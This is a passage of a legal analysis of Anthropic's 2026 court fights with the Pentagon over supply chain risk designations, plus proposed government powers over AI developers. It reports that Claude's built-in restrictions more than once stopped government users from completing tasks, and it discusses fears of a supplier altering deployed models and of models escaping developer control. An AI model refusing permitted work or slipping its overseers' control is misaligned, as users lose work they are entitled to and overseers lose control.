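The injunction returned both sides to where they stood on the morning of February 27. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, so Lin set a bond of only $100, which is money a plaintiff puts up in case an injunction turns out to be wrong. She also delayed the order for a week so the government could ask an appeals court for an emergency stay. The government appealed but never asked for a stay.

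The judge's injunction barred the Pentagon from punishing Anthropic but left it free to stop using the company's models. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off them, according to Fortune (2026), and would no longer depend on a single AI provider. Hegseth boasted that he had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever".

### The retaliation finding

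On August 27, Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on nearly all its claims. On the retaliation claim, the two sides disagreed about whether the company had engaged in protected speech and whether that speech had motivated the penalties.

The government argued that refusing a contract term is conduct, not speech. Lin answered that Anthropic had also explained its refusal in public, and that the limits on military AI are a matter of great public concern. She cited *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a public union's contract bargaining as speech on public issues. The government did not dispute that its actions would deter others.

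Lin relied mostly on the officials' own words to judge their motive. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", and Michael had listed its statements to the press among the reasons the risk it posed had grown. Trump and Hegseth also announced the penalties the day after Amodei's public refusal, before anyone at the Pentagon had written a risk assessment.

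The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin gave several reasons for doubting this:

- The same two limits had been in force throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude, while officials praised the company and cleared it for secret work.
- Nobody raised a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the news.
- Hegseth had considered the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential, and Michael was still trying to make a deal the day after the designation.
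- From April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that the company was offering for cyber defense. News reports cited by Lin say that the National Security Agency and NASA began using it.

The government's explanation for the blacklisting also changed. In March its lawyers argued that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had agreed to the Pentagon's terms. By the summer they were arguing that the company might tamper with its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the blacklisting by accepting the terms.

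Causation is still the most debatable part of Lin's ruling. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's statement, and he tied it to a contract term and a deadline. Trump complained that Anthropic was trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service", which sounds more like anger at the refusal than at the publicity. Lin read the accusation that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the Pentagon as a reference to public pressure, but it could equally mean hard bargaining. However, the government had to prove that it would have taken all the same steps without the speech. That was difficult because Michael had given the speech as a reason and Trump's ban covered agencies with no role in defense.

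Lin also addressed *Umbehr*, the trash hauler's case, which gives the government more room when it acts as a buyer. Judge Howell had avoided the *Umbehr* balancing test because Perkins Coie was not a contractor, but Anthropic did business with the Pentagon. Lin held that the test did not apply because a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies go far beyond managing a contract, and she wrote that the government would lose even if it did. Her reasoning protects companies that sell to the government, which Howell's did not. It would be much less useful to a company whose contract the Pentagon quietly declined to renew.

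Neither ruling involves *Egan*. The Pentagon used a procurement statute rather than revoking Anthropic's facility clearance, so Lin had no clearance decision to review.

### Due process and the statute

Lin's due process reasoning resembles Judge Ali's in the Zaid case. She reasoned that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. She drew on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, in which the D.C. Circuit had held nine days earlier that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a "Chinese military company". The government can skip advance notice in an emergency, but it had given itself six months to remove Claude.

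She thought advance notice might have changed the result, because Michael's memo was based on a mistake about the technology. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not contradict, that a deployed Claude model does not change by itself and that the company cannot alter it or shut it down. Changing the model requires replacing it with a new version, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test first.

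Lin also found that the Pentagon had violated Section 3252 in both substance and procedure:

- **The definition.** The statute is about covert sabotage. Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms, and she saw no articulable reason to expect it to turn saboteur.
- **Less intrusive measures.** Hegseth wrote that none were available, but nobody recorded considering any. He also left the required discussion out of six identical notices to Congress.
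- **The risk assessment.** Michael wrote it himself while negotiating with the company. He said a reorganization had given his office the task, but he did not say that anyone had amended the rule assigning it to the under secretary for intelligence.

She concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael produced his assessment one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. On March 17 he said under oath that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. But a week later, after the company had explained why it couldn't, he wrote only about the risk from updates.

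### The claim Anthropic lost

Anthropic also argued that Trump had no power, under any statute or the Constitution, to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected this claim because the company had cited procurement laws only in passing, and under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) a complaint that a president exceeded his authority under a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. Lin also found that Anthropic had not shown that Trump lacked independent constitutional authority to give the order.

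The judge blocked the ban because it was a punishment imposed without due process. She did not rule that a president can never tell agencies to stop using a product, so a future president who gave a believable reason unrelated to speech might be able to issue a similar order.

Lin found that the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had cut off Claude without legal authority. Five more, including NASA, won on that claim because they had taken only interim steps. She entered judgment on all claims for a few others, such as the Federal Reserve Board, because they had done nothing to carry out the ban.

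Lin ruled that Anthropic was entitled to a declaration that the actions were unlawful, an order setting aside the designation and Hegseth's directive, and a permanent injunction. She left the exact terms to a separate order. The government asked her to send the designation back to the Pentagon for correction while leaving it in force, but she thought the errors were too serious for that. She also refused to delay the injunction for another week, because the government had been under the preliminary one for five months without identifying any harm.

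### Did Lin discount the operational risk?

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that Michael called the March injunction a "disgrace" and wrote that it would keep Hegseth from freely choosing whom the military works with in its operations. Lin had left the Pentagon free to drop Claude, so this criticism is weak when applied to the Pentagon's own purchases, but it is stronger on three other points.

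**Future models.** The company that trains a model shapes its behavior in ways that tests can miss. Lin relied on evidence that the Pentagon tests each version with prompts resembling real tasks, but passing those tests doesn't prove that a model will behave the same way in combat. She answered that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, so it had time to hear Anthropic's side first. That is a good answer on due process, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

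Even if the Pentagon stops buying Claude, a contractor might still build it into a weapons system. Lin noted that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memo, and she suggested that ordinary purchasing rules could deal with it. But the rule she cited covers only firms that the government has suspended, debarred or proposed to debar, and it exempts off-the-shelf products. The Pentagon could more easily write a ban on Claude into the contracts for particular systems.

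Judge Lin asked for an articulable reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its models. Security officials would say that their job is to predict risks and act before they have such a reason. Judges have accepted similar reasoning about security clearances since *Egan*, and in September the D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk under the other statute.

The government gave Lin little reason to take the risk seriously. It dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, offered no evidence that testing was inadequate, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was its distrust of Anthropic, which it attributed largely to the company's public statements.

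### How rivals and their employees responded

OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon hours after Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic. In an internal memo that the news site *The Information* later published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" and called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about it "straight up lies".

Amodei was criticizing a competitor that had just replaced Anthropic, and his description is hard to check because the contract is not in the court record. But in January Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language, which suggests that OpenAI accepted some version of it. Hegseth had also told Amodei that "many other vendors" had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If that was true, Anthropic's bargaining position was weak from the start.

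Thirty-seven employees of several major AI companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March, and 38 did so for the final ruling. They argued that punishing Anthropic would discourage the people who understand AI best from debating its dangers. Trade associations for government contractors described the harm to their members, and a group of military leaders warned that the government's actions would damage readiness. This support was much more vocal than what SentinelOne got from the cybersecurity industry a year earlier, although employees who sign a brief don't speak for their employers.

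### What Anthropic lost

Lin's March ruling contains the best evidence of lost business, all from the four weeks before the injunction:

- Three government contractors ended their contracts with Anthropic or received government instructions to do so.
- Three deals worth more than $180 million in total collapsed when they were close to signing.
- A partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.
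- More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it.

Anthropic had expected several hundred million dollars of public sector revenue in 2026. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated that the government's actions could reduce the company's total revenue for the year by hundreds of millions to several billion dollars, depending on how broadly customers interpreted them. The higher figure is well above the expected government revenue, so most of a loss that large would have come from private companies that also sell to the Pentagon.

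These estimates came from Anthropic's own executives, and the range is very wide. The government pointed out that the company's revenue and valuation kept rising in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was in force by then, but customers may also have wanted Claude enough to accept the risk. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company still warned investors, in the prospectus for its share offering, that government actions could cost it revenue and harm its reputation.

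### The Ninth Circuit appeal

The government appealed the preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 (Axios, *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling*, 2026). On April 24, Lin refused to halt her case during the appeal (Law360, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al*, 2026). A few days later, the Ninth Circuit paused the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled on the other designation. The government had argued that the D.C. Circuit's ruling might narrow the issues or make the appeal unnecessary (MLex, 2026).

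The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on September 25, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*), so the reason for the pause may still apply.

The paused appeal concerns only the March injunction, which a final judgment normally replaces. To overturn the August ruling, the government would need to file a new appeal, usually within 60 days of the formal judgment. As of early December, there seem to be no reports that it has filed one.

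## Anthropic: the Washington appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon

Judge Lin could set aside only one of the two supply chain risk designations. When Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk on March 3, 2026, he also relied on Section 4713, and only the D.C. Circuit may hear challenges under that statute. On September 25, that court upheld the exclusion 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, who had written *Lee v. Garland*, wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. WilmerHale, one of the four firms that had defeated a Trump order the year before, represented Anthropic.

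### What Section 4713 allows

Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets the head of an agency keep a supplier's information technology out of the agency's work. The agency can refuse to contract with the supplier and can forbid its other contractors to use the supplier on agency jobs. Katsas sets out the usual procedure in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026):

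1. The agency head notifies the supplier and gives it a chance to respond.
2. The agency head finds in writing that national security requires the agency to reduce a supply chain risk in this way, and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".
3. In the same document, the agency head specifies what kinds of exclusion the agency may use.

If "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, the agency head can act first and notify the supplier "as soon as practicable" afterward. Hegseth used this procedure.

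Under the statute, a supply chain risk exists when "any person" might sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, at any stage from design to retirement. The person must do so to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works. Much of the case depended on whether "manipulate" requires a bad motive.

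Anthropic filed two cases on the same day because only the D.C. Circuit may review a supplier's exclusion, and the supplier must file there within 60 days. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) treats Sections 4713 and 3252 as separate powers, so a win under one does not cancel an exclusion under the other.

### The April refusal to suspend the designation

On March 11, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the exclusion while the court considered *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao refused on April 8 in an unsigned order with no dissent. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and decided the request by comparing the harm to each side, without predicting who would win.

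The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover lost business from the government even if it won. But they thought the harm was mostly financial. Anthropic had not shown that the exclusion was stopping it from speaking, and an advance hearing would have helped it only to save contracts. The judges also cited Amodei's statements against the company. He had told the public that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and had told employees that people saw Anthropic as "the heroes".

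The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against forcing the military to keep an "unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a war and having judges manage how the Pentagon gets "vital AI technology". It found that the balance clearly favored the Pentagon.

The order probably overstates what a suspension would have done. Two weeks earlier, Lin had blocked the other designation while leaving the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. A suspension in Washington could have worked the same way, and the Pentagon would mainly have lost its power to keep Claude out of contractors' work. The Pentagon itself also planned to keep using Claude for up to six more months. Anthropic had pointed out this contradiction in its request, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

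The judges left the merits open and agreed to hear the case quickly, so the order was a more limited victory than Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, claimed. He called it "a resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports.

The judges also asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. The law firm Jones Walker noted that Lin had relied on her finding that the company could not access a Claude model once the Pentagon had installed it. Jones Walker thought that if the Washington judges read the evidence the same way, the technical case for the second designation would fail too.

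### Trust and unpredictability

The argument on May 19 showed why that prediction failed. Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that even without the angry rhetoric and the worry about a remote off switch, the Pentagon would still have a concern because "the model is unpredictable" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), while Henderson saw no evidence that Anthropic had acted maliciously.

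Every large AI model is opaque, so opacity alone can't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, said the main issue was trust and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" from the company.

On June 3, while the judges were waiting for extra briefs, Hegseth refused Anthropic's request to reconsider the exclusion. Anthropic then had a second petition before the court, apparently challenging that refusal, and the judges combined the two cases.

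### How the majority read "manipulate" and "deny"

Anthropic argued that Congress wrote the 2018 law to guard against hostile states and other bad actors, but Katsas and Rao disagreed. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade group CCIA, quotes the definitions the judges used. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive or secrecy.

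On this reading, Anthropic's ordinary work on Claude fits the statute because the company arranges how Claude works and declines to allow some uses. It does so by training its models to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and to follow a written set of principles it calls a constitution. Katsas did not doubt that the company acted "with noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

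There is a decent textual argument for this. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, introducing unwanted functions, though it could have put it before the others. It also wrote "any person", whereas Section 3252 refers to an adversary.

The majority did not need to reject Lin's account of the technology, because the two courts largely agreed about what Anthropic could do to Claude and disagreed about whether it mattered. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic told the judges it had no back door or "kill switch". They answered that Anthropic reshapes Claude each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

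Katsas and Rao cited three facts to support the Pentagon's fears. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had stopped government users from completing tasks more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. Press reports in the evidence connected that dispute to the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood its executive's question.

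These facts don't fully match the dispute that led to the exclusion. The two limits Anthropic refused to drop, on mass surveillance and autonomous killing, were contract terms, separate from the refusals built into Claude. The majority's reasoning is strongest if the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would train those limits into a later version. That fear isn't absurd, because the company had said it would not give them up, but it is a prediction about what Anthropic might do.

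### The deference to the Pentagon

The majority gave the Pentagon "more deference" on predictions like that one because they involved "assessments of national security". In *Lee*, Katsas had held that courts could not hear the claims at all. Here, Congress had expressly provided for judicial review under Section 4713, so he and Rao examined the exclusion, but they required little from the Pentagon to justify it.

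Under Section 3252, Lin had faulted Hegseth because nobody recorded considering a less intrusive measure. On the same issue, Katsas and Rao accepted that he wanted "a clean break" without the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining how each contractor used Claude. But a complete ban is always quicker than a case-by-case review. If speed is a sufficient answer, an agency can nearly always say that no milder measure is reasonably available, and the requirement adds little.

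The majority justified its restraint by saying that the president and the defense secretary are responsible for war and must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). That is a good reason for judges not to tell the Pentagon which AI to use. It is a weaker reason to defer on what Congress meant by "manipulate", because judges have to answer questions of law themselves.

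### Henderson's dissent

Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. Judges often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, and here those words include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that "manipulate" covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also found in the law's legislative history that Congress had worried about "nefarious actors".

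Anthropic openly told the Pentagon what its limits were, and the Pentagon used Claude under those limits for about a year. In her view, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

Her reading also avoids a problem in the majority's. If "manipulate" means any skillful arrangement of a product, it already covers introducing an unwanted function without malice. That would make the word "maliciously" redundant, a result courts try to avoid. The majority can reply that Congress often lists overlapping examples, but it is odd to limit one item to malicious acts and then cover the same acts without malice a few words later.

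Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Legislative history is weaker evidence than the text, as Frazier accepts, and a law can cover more than the problem that prompted it. But a dictionary can't settle which of several ordinary meanings Congress chose, and Henderson had the better evidence on that question.

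She also objected that the majority had changed the meaning of "risk." She wrote that a supplier willing and able to enforce a restriction poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Security officials normally use the word for something that might go wrong, but a buyer knows about a published restriction before signing.

### Would any supplier with a restrictive license qualify?

An invented example helps to test the majority's definition. Suppose a company sells software that recognizes faces in video. Its public license forbids customers to use it on people at political protests. A military base wants to identify protesters outside its gates, and suppose the law allows that. The company has always been open about the restriction and has no ties to any foreign government. Whether it counts as a supply chain risk depends on how it could enforce its license:

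- **The software refuses.** The company has designed the product so that it won't process video of protests. It has arranged the design and declined to allow a use, so it clearly qualifies.
- **The limit is only in the license, but the company sends updates.** Nothing in the software stops the base today, though the company could add a block next month. The statute covers the risk that someone "may" manipulate a product, so the company probably qualifies if officials believe it would act. This is close to Anthropic's own position on its two contract limits.
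- **The limit is only in the license, and the company has no further contact with the product.** It sold a finished copy with no updates or support. It could sue the base for breaking the license, but it couldn't change how the software works. It probably does not qualify, because a lawsuit doesn't manipulate a product in any ordinary sense.

The majority's definition covers most companies that sell modern software, though not every supplier with such a license. It may also cover suppliers with no restrictions, since anyone who sends updates could add restrictions later. Henderson would exclude all three versions of this company because it hid nothing.

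An agency head would still have to find that an exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure was reasonably available. Most officials would not want to ban a useful product over one clause they never expected to matter to them. The company could also bring constitutional claims. But after this ruling, the definition itself would rarely stop an agency that wanted to exclude a supplier for its license terms.

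A later court could limit the damage by confining the decision to its facts. Katsas and Rao had evidence of past refusals and of a dispute about a live operation. A supplier with no such history could argue that the Pentagon lacked the "ample support" it had here. But agency lawyers will quote the court's dictionary definitions, which contain no such limit.

Henderson was most worried about the company that replaces Anthropic. She warned that it would have to accept Hegseth's terms or "risk being designated a national security threat". That threat gives the Pentagon an advantage in contract talks that ordinary customers don't have. A customer who dislikes a license can refuse to buy, but normally can't stop the seller from supplying the customer's other contractors.

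### Notice and due process

Anthropic argued that the Pentagon had no real emergency and should have heard from the company first. In its later petition for rehearing, Anthropic complained that Hegseth had invoked urgency in "a single conclusory sentence", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

The majority held that any mistake about the timing was harmless. Anthropic received notice on March 4, effective immediately. The Pentagon sent its supporting material on March 19, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth rejected its response on June 3. The judges wrote that because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge", it could no longer show that an earlier hearing would have helped.

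Courts usually require a party to show that a procedural mistake made a difference, but this version of the rule is generous to the government. By the time Anthropic got its hearing, Hegseth had publicly called the decision final, the Pentagon had canceled contracts, and its lawyers were defending the exclusion in two courts. An official in that position is much less likely to change course than one who has not yet acted. Under this rule, an agency that skips the advance hearing could cure the error by holding one afterward and rejecting the supplier's arguments.

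The majority rejected the constitutional claim for a similar reason, holding that the Pentagon's need to move quickly allowed it to exclude Anthropic first and give it notice and a chance to respond afterward. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about the other designation, partly because the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude. Six months does not prove there was no urgency, because replacing software during a war takes time, but the Pentagon could have started looking for a replacement while it waited for Anthropic's reply.

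The ruling is also in some tension with *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided a month earlier and which Lin had drawn on. In its petition, Anthropic says it received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations", because the court's earlier cases require advance notice unless the government shows a particular need to skip it.

### Why the retaliation claim failed

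The court in San Francisco had sided with Anthropic on all three parts of a retaliation claim. In Washington, the majority accepted that the company's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion. The majority wrote that the Pentagon had acted because of Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term", not because the company supported more regulation of AI.

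Solid evidence supports the first half of that sentence, since Hegseth had threatened the designation before Amodei publicly refused. The Section 4713 exclusion is also narrower than the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott that Lin reviewed, and more closely connected to the contract dispute.

The majority's contrast between a contract term and support for regulation leaves out most of the speech in dispute. Anthropic had also explained in public why it would not accept the Pentagon's terms. An official can object to both a refusal and the speech that accompanies it. Michael's memo, on which the Pentagon also relied in Washington, and Hegseth's public attack on the company both complained about what Anthropic had said.

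The two courts conflict on this point. Lin found direct evidence that speech had motivated the Section 3252 designation, which Hegseth made on the same day as the other one, after the same quarrel and with the same memo. It is hard to see how he could have retaliated with one designation and not the other.

### How both rulings can stand

The rulings' statutory interpretations are easier to reconcile. The majority said that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252's narrower definition, but that her decision did not control a case under the broader law.

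| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose acts count | An adversary's | Any person's |
| What an exclusion can cover | The Pentagon's national security systems | An agency's information technology more generally |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required | Required first, unless the matter is urgent |
| Which court decided | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

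Both rulings stand on the constitutional claims because neither court has authority over the other. The San Francisco judge sits in the Ninth Circuit, where decisions by the appeals court in Washington are not binding. Only the Supreme Court can issue a ruling that binds both courts.

On September 3, a week after Lin's final ruling, the Pentagon stated that the designation remained in place. That was true of the designation under Section 4713, which she had no power to review. It bars Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and bars other contractors from using the company on Pentagon work. Contractors may still use Claude for their other customers, as the D.C. Circuit noted in April. Lin's court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, had ruled against Trump's order to civilian agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all ties.

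So a defense company may use Claude to run its customer service desk but not to write software it is delivering to the Army. Before Lin's rulings, the ban Hegseth announced had covered both uses.

Civilian agencies could try to reach the same result through Section 4713, which is open to every agency head. In April the judges mentioned the losses Anthropic would face if other agencies followed the Pentagon's lead. Each agency would have to make its own findings, and any agency covered by Lin's injunction would also have to show that it wasn't just carrying out Trump's order. But any challenge by Anthropic would go to the D.C. Circuit, where this ruling is now precedent.

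### The case for reliable tools in wartime

Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including ones from 149 former judges, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Catholic theologians. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wrote the only brief supporting the Pentagon.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues against Lin's decision, and his argument also applies to Henderson's dissent. He agrees that officials can't end judicial review just by invoking national security, and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin paid too little attention to what happens when the supplier of a critical tool "reserves control over lawful military uses". Commanders need to know before an operation starts that their software will do what they ask.

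This concern is reasonable even if the supplier publishes its policy, because the restriction could still stop the software from carrying out a commander's order.

That supports removing Claude from systems where a refusal could get someone killed. It is weaker support for a ban on all Pentagon work, including a contractor's use of Claude to draft a Navy training manual. It also doesn't show that Congress meant this statute to be used this way. The Pentagon can choose another supplier, or require in its contracts that critical software perform every lawful task. Those methods would have taken longer, but they would not have labeled Anthropic a security threat.

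### Contractors and trade groups

Technology trade groups had opposed the designation from the start. TechNet, CCIA and two others filed a joint brief in April as the Industry Trade Associations (2026). That month CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said the conflicting court decisions were creating "substantial business uncertainty", according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

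After the September ruling, the trade group CCIA warned that the court had turned a defense against foreign spying into a "potentially coercive mechanism" for federal purchasing. The majority's definition supports this warning, because it would apply to many of the products that technology companies sell to the government.

Contractors' more immediate problem is finding out where they use Claude. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The ruling does not require them to stop entirely, but a company that uses the same software for all its customers may find it cheaper to drop Claude than to prove that none of it reached a Pentagon project. Anthropic can therefore lose business that the Pentagon has no power to forbid.

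### The request for rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider their ruling or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without requiring evidence of hostility or bad motive. At least a week later, former defense secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

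The court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings for the executive branch. Those cases show that the full court is willing to step in, but not how often it has refused similar requests. Appeals courts turn down most requests for rehearing.

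Anthropic's case has some of the features that can lead a full court to rehear a case: a divided panel, a statute no appeals court had interpreted this way before, and a conflict with another court over the same events. If the judges agree to rehear it, they will normally set aside the September judgment while they consider the case. The exclusion would remain in force, because the court refused in April to suspend it.

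## Security-access powers over frontier AI companies

Anthropic lost military work when the Pentagon excluded it, but the company could still train new models and sell them to everyone else. Some of the powers now proposed would go further by letting officials decide whether a company may train, release or even use its own model. One idea is to require a government clearance for any work on the model.

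### What officials can already do

AI companies need clearances only for classified work. Anthropic waited 18 months for its facility clearance, and the government could suspend it overnight, but the same engineers could still build the next commercial model. Contract terms are similarly limited to government work. Since Hegseth's memo of January 2026, companies selling AI to the Pentagon have had to accept "any lawful use" of it. If a company refuses, officials can buy from another without finding that the refusal endangers anyone.

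A newer arrangement covers models that may have nothing to do with government work. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that lets companies submit their most powerful models for review up to 30 days before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Companies can decline (Newsday, 2026). Several had already agreed in May to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, early access to their models, according to the accounting firm EY.

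The detailed framework behind the June order was still confidential in September, when a group of AI policy advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish it. As long as the terms are secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat every company alike.

The commitment to hire outside auditors comes from a different agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump published on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, in *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The six signers are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December they agreed to hire an external auditor and form a safety team by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor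 model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A company that breaks these promises faces no legal penalty, but it made them to officials who control other things it wants. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed on the dates, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, is a vice chair. The accord is at least public, unlike Kirkland's deal, whose only written terms were in Trump's post. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is also considering giving the accord legal force.

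### Clearing everyone who can copy a model

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's permission or safeguards. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the leading labs would need intense vetting and security clearances for their staff, along with constant monitoring.

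In nuclear weapons work, people need a government clearance to see certain information, even if a private company produced it. No major AI bill seems to follow this precedent. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for developers to guard against threats "from both outside and inside the company" and to share details of their security with an agency on request. Under this proposal, the company would still choose its own staff.

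### The FRONTIER Act

The main AI safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". To qualify, the risk must involve a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also come from the model helping someone make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

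The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out this procedure:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the secretary can act first, but must explain why in writing.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must share the information behind the order, show that "adequate evidence" supports it, and decide within 30 days of the request.
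3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the suspension going, the secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.
5. Once there is a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The suspension continues unless the judge stops it.

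The gap before the fifth step is the most worrying part. While an order is provisional, a company may go to court only to argue that the law itself, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. A retaliation claim is about why the secretary used a valid power, so it would probably have to wait for a final order. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the company might never get a ruling. A judge might rely on *Webster v. Doe* to hear the claim anyway.

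An order can also cover "particular persons or categories of persons". This lets the secretary lock out only a suspected thief, for example. But the secretary could also bar named employees from their own company's model, which would work much like suspending their clearances.

The bill would also limit the president. No official, "including the President", could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure, and a company could sue at once over any other attempt. But the limit covers only restrictions based on such a risk, so a president who suspended clearances in the "national interest", as Trump did with the law firms, could say that it did not apply.

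The largest developers would also have to give licensed verifiers access to their records, staff and systems, or pay penalties of up to $1 million a day. The verifiers would report at least every six months and tell the secretary within 72 hours about any imminent risk. The bill would require them to prove that they are independent of the AI industry, but not of the administration, which would issue and revoke their licenses.

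The sponsors seem to have given the executive more power as they revised the draft. Under an earlier version, a state or federal attorney general would have asked a court to block a dangerous model, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's outline

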